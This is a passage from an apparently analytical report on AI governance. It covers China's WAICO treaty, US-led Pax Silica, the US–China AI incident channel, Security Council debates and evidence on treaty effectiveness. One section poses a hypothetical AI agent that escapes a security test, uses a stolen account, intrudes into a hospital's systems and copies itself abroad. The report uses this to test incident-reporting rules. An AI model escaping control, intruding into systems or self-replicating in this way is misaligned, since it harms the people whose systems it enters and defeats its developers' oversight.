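| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
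| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 or EU country is on the list. India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Barbados might have seemed natural members, but they are missing too. The leaders of the last three all demanded a greater share in AI or its rules at the UN in September.

### Purposes, votes and money

The fullest account of the agreement comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The agreement sets out four purposes: developing human-centred AI that everyone can use, widening international cooperation, narrowing the divide between countries, and dealing together with AI's risks. It covers only civilian AI and gives the organisation six functions:

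1. Run a platform that matches members' needs with what other members can supply.
2. Help countries build the skills and institutions to use AI.
3. Coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.
4. Encourage scientific cooperation and joint open-source projects.
5. Promote global governance of AI in line with the UN's work.
6. Cooperate with other international organisations.

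A Council of all members would make decisions, and a Secretariat would carry them out. The Council would meet in plenary session every year and elect a chair, taking into account fair representation of the world's regions. It could also admit observers and set up working groups.

At least two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. They must first seek consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. No single country, including China, could block a decision in such a vote. By contrast, China and the United States would each have a veto on the council in the MIRI draft treaty.

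Members would pay yearly contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. The Council could also consider members' level of development. Other governments, companies and individuals could contribute if the Council approved and the money did not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO could also earn revenue from joint projects, and Magliveras takes this to mean that it may sell services. A company could therefore help fund the platform through which it finds customers, so it matters a good deal how strictly the Council applies the conditions on outside contributions.

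### One ratification short

The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026. The Russian news agency Sputnik reported that on 18 November the Russian government published a decision to accept the agreement, which has the same legal effect as ratification once Russia's foreign ministry has notified China. That left the agreement one ratification short.

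This is much faster than the Council of Europe's AI convention, partly because the requirement is low. Magliveras points out that if the organisation began work with three members, two of them would be a quorum and could take decisions without the third, which would make it an arrangement between two countries. Other signatories may ratify soon enough to prevent this, but nothing obliges them to, and a disappointed member can leave on a year's notice.

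### What members would get

Training is the most definite offer. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that the July conference brought 5,000 specialised AI training places for developing countries. If the other 37 founding members shared all of them equally, each would get about 135. That would make a real difference to a regulator with few staff, but it would matter less to a country trying to build an AI industry.

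Anyone can already download open-weight models, including Chinese ones, so a country gains less from shared models than from help adapting a model to its own languages and funding for the computers to run it. Ethiopia is a signatory, and some of its people speak Tigrinya, which machine translation still handles badly. A joint project to collect good Tigrinya data would be modest for an international organisation, but more useful than another declaration.

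Computing power is the least certain benefit. None of the six functions commits members to a shared pool of it. Tanner and colleagues report that China's economic planning agency published its own action plan for AI cooperation at the conference, with computing as one of its eight areas. But China would find computing power hard to share, because it has far less than the United States and American export controls make it harder to buy more.

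The matching platform could bring quicker results. A health ministry in Zambia might describe the software it needs for reading chest X-rays, and the organisation would put it in touch with suppliers, most of them probably Chinese. China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and SESEC notes that most other members have limited technical capabilities.

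Finally, members would have a vote on common standards. This would be new for countries outside the G7 and the OECD, although the standards may end up as only recommendations.

### No inspectors and no limits

Addressing AI's risks is one of WAICO's purposes, but its functions give it few means of doing so. They do not include inspecting data centres, testing models before release, setting a compute threshold or responding to an emergency. Military AI, another source of danger, is outside its scope. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. Members seem unlikely to agree to that soon, since the agreed functions concern coordinating rules and building consensus, and many of these governments signed to get more AI.

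The World AI Cooperation Organization offers little to people mainly worried about human extinction, even though China is one of the two countries they most want in an agreement. China discusses AI incidents with the United States separately.

WAICO does not govern the most capable models, which is a gap because China presents it as a body for global governance. Without that claim, it would be fair not to judge WAICO by a task it was never given, just as the World Bank is not expected to inspect nuclear reactors.

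### Pax Silica and the AI opportunity statement

The United States has also been gathering partners. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Argentina, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The summit also produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, in which the United States and 34 other countries supported a pro-growth approach to AI.

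| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI opportunity statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | China | United States | United States |
| Form | Treaty, not yet in force | Non-binding declaration | Joint statement |
| Participants | 38 founding members | 24 signatories | 35 countries |
| Main subject | Access to AI, training, coordination of rules | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | Growth through AI |

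Pax Silica has a looser legal form than WAICO but may have practical effects sooner. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each. The grants would fund a system to certify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. If the pilot works, other Pax Silica economies would follow. WAICO has not yet set its members' contributions or settled its leadership.

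Neither American grouping would restrain frontier AI any more than WAICO would. They also offer governments different things. A country with a port, a mine or a chip factory can contribute to Pax Silica, while one that has none of these and mainly needs trained people may be more interested in WAICO.

### Chinese technology and Chinese rules

The most common suspicion is that WAICO exists to spread Chinese products and standards. The Chinese business publication Caixin Global (2026) wrote that the launch underscored Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. It leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards in practice.

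Member countries could come to depend on Chinese AI without being forced to. Officials might train on Chinese models, their ministry might buy software that runs on them, and a working group might then write a technical standard that this software already meets. After a few years, changing supplier would mean retraining staff and replacing equipment. Having only an equal vote in the Council would do little to limit China's influence, which would come from being the main supplier.

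The objection is sound, but it also applies to the United States. CSIS explains that an American order of July 2025 aims at the worldwide adoption of American AI technology, standards and governance models. A government that depends on foreign AI will probably import its supplier's standards. Its best protection is to have more than one supplier, which WAICO membership does not forbid.

WAICO is committed to respecting national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", according to SESEC. This raises a human rights concern because governments could read it as a promise not to criticise how other members use AI at home, and the signatories include Belarus, Iran and Myanmar. The Council of Europe's convention would at least require its parties to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system had violated. A surveillance system that a member bought through the matching platform might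 come with no such requirement.

### Overlap with the UN

WAICO is outside the UN system, though one of its functions is to support the UN's work on AI. Guterres showed his approval by attending the signing and telling the conference that the organisation was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

The organization duplicates UN work. The UN already has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, and much of the demand for training is also on its agenda. In July its telecommunications agency launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include the leaders of countries such as Rwanda and Nigeria and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. A small foreign ministry cannot send a competent official to all of these.

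But the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, while WAICO would meet every year and have staff working between meetings. Magliveras argues that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding regulation, which makes bodies like WAICO more important. He also mentions the suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN. That seems likely, and not improper in itself, since the G7 and the EU do the same. It would become a problem if members arrived at the UN with positions already settled in Shanghai and no room to bargain.

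### Two blocs, with some overlap

China and Russia are on WAICO's side and the G7 is on Pax Silica's, but some countries have ties to both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's agreement in July, when its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in the field. Brazil and Kenya were partner countries at the G7 summit in Évian a month before they signed WAICO's agreement.

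For now these governments can accept offers from both sides. That could change if either power required loyalty in exchange for access to its technology, for instance if the United States refused advanced chips to countries that let Chinese companies run their data centres. A certification system for shipments, like the one planned for Panama, would make such a rule easier to apply. The two powers' later demands are therefore more likely to divide countries into blocs than the signatures themselves.

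### The case from outside the clubs

China responds to its critics that existing arrangements were already exclusive. At the UN in September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Iraq, speaking for the G77, a large group of developing countries, asked for the UN's new dialogue to address gaps in infrastructure and skills. In November, the state newspaper Economic Daily similarly argued that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance is fragmented, although adding a new organisation does little to reduce that fragmentation.

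The complaint about exclusion is justified. The G7 wrote its code of conduct without most of the world, and many governments at the Geneva Dialogue were new to such discussions. China has its own reasons for making the complaint. CSIS's analysts think it sees global governance as a way to weaken American leadership and gain goodwill. That self-interest doesn't make the complaint wrong, and the governments that signed presumably know how China benefits.

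The second reply is that access is a matter of governance. The UN's scientific panel gives this some support, since it attributed the AI divide to countries' unequal capacity to influence the technology's development as well as to unequal access. Even with legal powers, a ministry cannot regulate a model that none of its staff can test. Training an official to find out why a benefit system rejects disabled applicants is therefore both development aid and regulation.

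A seat in the Shanghai-based organization gives Kenya or Indonesia no say over OpenAI or Google, because the United States has not joined. It gives them a say over Chinese developers only if China lets the Council's decisions apply to those developers.

### Evidence of something more than a forum

The third ratification will mean little by itself, because any signatory could provide it. It would mean more if Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all ratified, because they have other partners to choose from and enough influence to outvote or embarrass China. If China pays nearly all of the first budget, members' formally equal votes will matter little.

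After that, the useful evidence would be how many people finished the training and now work in their own governments, whether members get computing time they could not otherwise afford, and how many of the platform's contracts go to companies outside China. The organisation would have to publish this information and preferably let somebody else check it.

The Council could ask developers in member states to report serious incidents or share the results of safety tests. Nearly all the frontier developers affected would be Chinese, so China would have to decide whether to accept rules for its own companies from an organisation it founded, perhaps after being outvoted.

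## The US–China incident channel and the Security Council

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, separate from WAICO and the UN. The White House announced it on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and China confirmed it the next day. On 23 September the US government had told the Security Council that talking about AI must not turn into governing it internationally, and a bilateral channel is one of the few arrangements the United States will still accept.

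### What each government announced

The American text on AI is three sentences long, and the Chinese text is nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Already established | Agreed to establish |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
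| Incident channel | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's English statement, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

Neither the United States nor China defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or listed what a warning should contain. They also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

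The Chinese statement also mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces. It lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, so it is unclear which would cover an incident involving a military AI system.

The dialogue began during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes an exchange on AI during economic consultations that September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but Biden administration officials met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. Linking AI to trade gives both governments a reason to keep meeting, though a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the safety talks.

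### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian news agency Sputnik reported Bessent as saying that the two governments were still setting up the channel.

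Bessent afterwards announced an agreement on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), a Reuters report, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It still covers more than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

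It is unclear whether the separate dialogue session due in November took place. The Reuters report on Shenzhen mentions neither the session nor the channel. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the session as scheduled for that month.

Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished an early autumn commentary on what the session was supposed to settle, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries would work on specifics in November. According to the commentary, they still had to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. As of early December,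 neither government had published answers to these questions in its account of the summits.

### The hotline of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when some messages between the leaders took around half a day to arrive. In a memorandum of June 1963, the two governments agreed to create a telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as backup. The line carried text, which reduced the risk of misunderstanding and gave each leader time to think.

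The memorandum commits each government only to keep its end of the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It does not oblige either side to report anything. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. To keep Soviet commanders from mistaking American aircraft for a strike force, Johnson explained in one message that the planes were flying towards the USS *Liberty*, a ship that Israel had attacked.

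In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that could detonate one of their own nuclear weapons. This may be the closest precedent for reporting an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because it covers events that neither government intended.

The United States and China have had their own leaders' hotline since 1998 and defence hotline since 2008, with a poorer record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the US defence secretary. A working line would be of little use in an AI emergency if officials needed political permission to answer it.

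### The incidents at sea agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, and some collided. The agreement of May 1972 set rules for commanders, such as keeping a safe distance and not simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships.

It also requires each navy to broadcast a radio warning to shipping, normally three to five days before doing anything on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, each navy must pass information to the other country's naval attaché in its own capital. Officers from both navies meet every year to review what has happened.

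Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and the yearly meetings continued through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet government disputed their right to be in those waters. The agreement worked best for accidents and reckless seamanship, which neither navy wanted. Runaway AI agents probably belong in the same category. Under an AI equivalent, computer security teams could meet every year to review cases.

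### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet authorities said nothing publicly for almost three days. Other countries learned that something had happened when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. In September governments adopted a convention on early notification, which entered into force the following month.

A state must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then send details such as the likely cause, the weather and the protective measures it has planned. Every party names a contact point.

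Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. But in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, while Russia denied responsibility. The amounts were too small to harm people in the rest of Europe, so a government could also have argued that it had no duty to report the release. Even a detailed rule leaves some room for such arguments, and the AI channel has no published rule.

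| Instrument | What a state must report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Nothing | The other country's leader | In an emergency, if it chooses |
| 1972 incidents at sea agreement | Dangerous activities; collisions and other incidents | Shipping, by radio; the other navy's attaché | Usually 3–5 days ahead for activities; no deadline for incidents |
| 1986 notification convention | Accidents whose radiation may affect another country's safety | Affected states and the IAEA | At once |
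| 2026 AI channel | "Incidents", undefined | The other government | Not specified |

A government that fails to report a nuclear accident under the 1986 convention is likely to be found out, because other countries can measure the radiation. AI governance lacks this advantage, because an escaped AI agent can hide its origin, and the country it came from may be the only one able to identify it.

### An agent that crosses the Pacific

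Suppose that late on a Saturday, a Hangzhou company's AI agent escapes from a security test. It uses a stolen account to rent servers in Singapore and then breaks into the scheduling system of a hospital group in Ohio.

On Sunday morning the company notices that the agent is missing. China's government cannot warn anyone until the company tells it, and the September announcement places no duty on companies. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the company may think it has only had a failed test. If the agent had come from California, the state's SB-53 would normally give a large developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. The report would go to a state agency, not the officials who run the channel.

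Once officials in Beijing know about the escape, they have to decide whether it counts as an incident. The agent has moved some operations to different days, but nobody has been hurt. If Beijing waits for proof of serious harm, its warning will come too late to be much use, but American officials may stop reading the messages if it reports every escaped agent.

They then need someone to contact. Bessent has been the main American spokesman for the dialogue, but removing an intruder from a hospital's computers would not be the Treasury's job. Neither government has said whether anyone will staff the channel on weekends.

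A useful message would include the rented servers' addresses and identify the stolen account and the software flaw that the agent exploited. The company may want to keep some of this secret, and Chinese intelligence agencies may not want to reveal a flaw they could use themselves. The agreement does not list any information that a government must share.

American officials also have to decide whether to believe the message. From Ohio, an escaped agent looks much like a Chinese cyberattack, and a government that had launched an attack could use the channel to pass it off as an accident. The announcement does not provide for American investigators to examine the company's records or question its engineers. An early warning would still be some evidence of good faith, especially if it helped the hospital remove the agent.

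By Monday the agent has copied itself to a university in Brazil. Neither China nor the United States has promised to notify Brazil or Singapore, where the servers are. The agreement also leaves open whether the company must switch off similar agents and who pays the hospital. If Beijing had kept quiet and Washington had found out from the hospital, the only penalty would have been whatever the US government chose to impose.

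The channel could still help, because a call on Sunday might stop American officials from treating an accident as an attack and retaliating. The 1963 hotline served the same purpose without any reporting rules, but it connected two leaders who already knew there was a crisis. With an escaped AI agent, the hard part may be recognising the crisis early enough.

### The Security Council takes up AI

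The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. The United States convened another in December 2024, and South Korea a third in September 2025. France used its presidency to arrange the meeting on frontier AI of 23 September 2026.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argues that AI falls within the Council's remit because it threatens international peace and security, for which the UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility. In France's view, AI does this by making it easier to obtain knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, including knowledge of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons.

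This reasoning has precedents. In 2004 the Council obliged every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace, although no country had attacked another. The first precedent supports France's position on misuse, and the second suggests that the Council could also act on an AI system that nobody controls. In principle, the Council could require all UN members to report serious AI incidents without waiting for states to ratify a treaty, but China or the United States could veto the resolution.

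Sam Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether the estimate was 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. He said that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He said these standards should not protect established companies from competitors. In his essay that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and asked for limits on the rate of progress.

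Altman also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. This is a better design than the one the White House announced two days later. In the Ohio case, the hospital's technicians and the company's engineers would know the most about the agent, and a line between governments would reach them only if officials passed the message on.

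China has supported a larger role for the UN in AI governance since 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative backed UN talks on an international institution for AI. Xi was more cautious with Trump. According to Xinhua's account of their White House talks, he said the two countries should not guard against each other and should work together to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Both positions suit China, which gains influence among developing countries at the UN and recognition as an equal in Washington.

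Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The meeting was a briefing, a format for hearing speakers rather than taking decisions.

### How the American position changed

Three years earlier the United States had been willing to support joint texts. It endorsed the Bletchley summit's declaration in November 2023, as did China. In March 2024 it led the negotiations on the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. Neither text gave an international body power over American companies.

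The US position changed in President Trump's second term. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and advised other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. That September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

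One reason is that the administration believes broad regulation slows useful innovation and concentrates control of the technology. It also objects that an international body would give authoritarian governments, which use AI to censor and watch their own citizens, a say in rules for American companies. It prefers to cooperate with like-minded countries and leave regulation to national governments, which in a democracy answer to voters. Finally, it regards America's lead in AI as protection. AsiaOne reports that Bessent calls this lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump gave the same priority to US leadership in September when he explained his reluctance to add new guardrails.

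The worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable, because a body where every state has a vote could approve standards that make surveillance easier. The United States would then have to comply or be seen to break the rules. The argument about innovation is harder to judge without a specific proposal, since a duty to report accidents burdens a company far less than a cap on training.

The argument from leadership is the weakest, because a lead over China does not protect Americans from their own companies' mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were American. New kinds of failure may even appear first in the leading country, which gives its rivals a good reason to want prompt warnings.

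The administration can accept the incident channel without contradicting these views, because each government decides what to send and no third party can judge it. That will become harder if the two governments try to make the channel useful by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident and how quickly to report one, because their agreement would be a small international standard. The standard would become broader if they also agreed on how developers should test models before release, which Bessent's plan to exchange good practice might eventually allow.

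### Whether a channel grows into something larger

Supporters of a modest start can point to the Cold War. Seven weeks after the hotline memorandum, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The agreement on nuclear accidents and the first limits on long-range missiles followed within nine years. The United States and the Soviet Union later extended their 1972 naval agreement to protect civilian ships, and the Soviet Union then reached similar agreements with other navies.

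The hotline probably did not cause the test ban, however. Negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a reason to finish it and to install the hotline. China and the United States have had hotlines for years without reaching a comparable arms control treaty. The 2024 talks in Geneva did not lead to regular meetings on AI either.

A channel is more likely to lead to further agreements if it requires people to meet and discuss real cases. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary applies this argument to AI, saying that without notifications there is no record of cases, and without a record nobody can see how the risks are changing. The yearly naval meetings produced such a record. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Wang Zichen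 of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees signs of this in the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The channel could also become a substitute for more demanding measures. A government that opposes binding rules can cite it as proof that it is already dealing with the danger. Abiri points out that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Smaller countries also have reason to worry that the two powers might settle an incident between themselves without telling the other countries it affected.

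Neither outcome is certain, but the governments could make the better one more likely without creating an agency. They could publish their definition of an incident, hold the dialogue on fixed dates and let other countries join the channel. The 1986 convention shows that a duty to notify can work among many states, each with its own contact point. The G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, would be a natural place to propose this because it includes both powers.

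Political disputes may be the first obstacle. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that Trump and Xi left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

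## Whether treaties change behaviour, and whether to build one agency or several

China and the United States agreed on an incident channel in a few sentences, but a treaty among many states would take years to negotiate. Governments therefore need some idea of whether treaties work. They also have to decide whether to put AI under one organisation or leave it to the growing number that already deal with it.

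### What 224 studies found

In 2022, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the first systematic review of the evidence on treaties' effects, by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects statistically, Hoffman explains on the Democracy Without Borders website. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, according to Poirier's interview with Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?* The analysis covered 53 treaties.

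The studies measured very different things, such as child labour, health and trade, so the team converted every result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If a treaty seems to raise trade by 6 per cent and the standard error is 3 percentage points, Z is 2, just enough to count as statistically significant by the usual standard.

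*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall. Some results were the opposite of the intended effect. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to a decrease.

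The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or other consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on national reports and a conference with no power to punish.

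Agreements had larger effects when fewer countries negotiated them, especially when there were fewer than about five. Studies found the largest effects around the time of signing, before most treaties had legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating may itself change behaviour, because it brings officials together and attracts public attention.

### What the synthesis leaves out

Governments choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members differ from the start. Some research finds more human rights abuses in countries that have signed human rights treaties. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu argues that this probably reflects which countries sign rather than the treaties' effects. For the Convention on the Rights of the Child, researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members, because every UN member except the United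 States has joined.

The finding on enforcement has the same weakness. A government accepts penalties more readily if it already expects to comply, so enforcement clauses may be a sign of commitment more than a cause of it.

A treaty with "no measurable effect" may still have had an effect. Z depends on how much data a study has as well as on how much a treaty achieves, and security treaties often aim to prevent rare events, such as a war or another country acquiring nuclear weapons. Even a valuable treaty might therefore show little statistical effect.

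The synthesis excluded agreements between only two countries, which is its most important omission for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI development. Another agreement between the two countries, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, led them to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles in about three years. It had inspectors but no court or fines. Each side had to fear that the other would leave and rebuild its missiles. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations.

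Poirier and Hoffman advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Their evidence is a good reason to doubt large treaties that only require reports, but it is a poor guide to a deal between the United States and China.

### Evidence from arms control

Researchers have done more statistical work on nuclear non-proliferation than on most security subjects, but they still disagree. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

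In 2016 Lupu and Matthew Fuhrmann tried to correct for the fact that countries choose whether to join. They paired cases that looked very similar, including in how likely the country was to ratify, but where only one had ratified. They estimated that a treaty member had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for a non-member. If that is right, membership cut the risk by about five-sixths.

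Matching cannot correct for differences that researchers cannot observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to appear uninterested. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but thinks the question may never be answered definitively.

The treaty sets no penalties, but other governments have imposed sanctions on states that broke it and have sometimes attacked them militarily. Enforcement may therefore matter even where a treaty doesn't provide for it, and a comparison of treaty texts would not capture this effect.

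For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 diplomats and other experts and examined ten arms control agreements. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction had done best as a group. The factor most closely associated with failure was difficulty separating a technology's civilian and military uses, which is clearly a problem for AI. Failure was also associated with the impression that a treaty lets advanced countries keep their lead, a complaint many governments already make about AI.

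The Chemical Weapons Convention succeeded although many of the chemicals it controls have civilian uses. Bennett's interviewees thought it was close to a miracle that the treaty existed, and several powerful countries had pushed for it at an unusually favourable time. The interviewees also said that verification makes a treaty harder to conclude but more effective once it exists. Bennett chose the ten agreements partly for their wide membership and good compliance, so they are weak evidence of how often arms control fails.

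### From proposal to entry into force

The table's dates for arms control treaties come mainly from Bennett. For the AI convention, the starting date is when governments set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible.

| Treaty | Proposed | Text agreed | In force | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1966 | 1966 | 1967 | Just over 1 year |
| Landmine ban | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | Just over 2 years |
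| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 6 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1961 | 1968 | 1970 | 8 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1992 | 1997 | 29 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban | 1993 | 1996 | Not in force | 33 years so far |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | 2024 | Not in force | 7 years so far |

A treaty can be delayed while governments negotiate the text or while they bring it into force. Governments took 24 years to agree on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention but only five more to bring it into force, while the test ban's text was ready in three years. In Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list of about 50 agreements, the median wait after agreement was under two years for treaties that were not mainly about intellectual property. The test ban has waited longer because 44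 named states have to ratify it, and several have not. A frontier AI treaty that required both American and Chinese ratification could be held up in the same way. Still, a treaty can do some good before it enters into force. The test ban's monitoring network already operates in part, and Bennett's interviewees credit it with strengthening the norm against testing.

AI changes too fast for most of these timetables. METR's latest estimate is that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years the landmine ban took. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a compute threshold proposed at the start of an eight-year process would be more than 6,000 times too high by the end.

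A smaller group can move faster. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. The 19 countries in the 1947 round took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while the 125 parties in the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent.

Governments can also prepare before an agreement is politically possible. Most of the treaties Bennett studied drew on years of technical work on definitions and verification, which negotiators could use once relations improved. The chip registers and monitoring methods now in development could serve the same purpose for AI.

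### The case for one organisation

Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization oversees most trade rules, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

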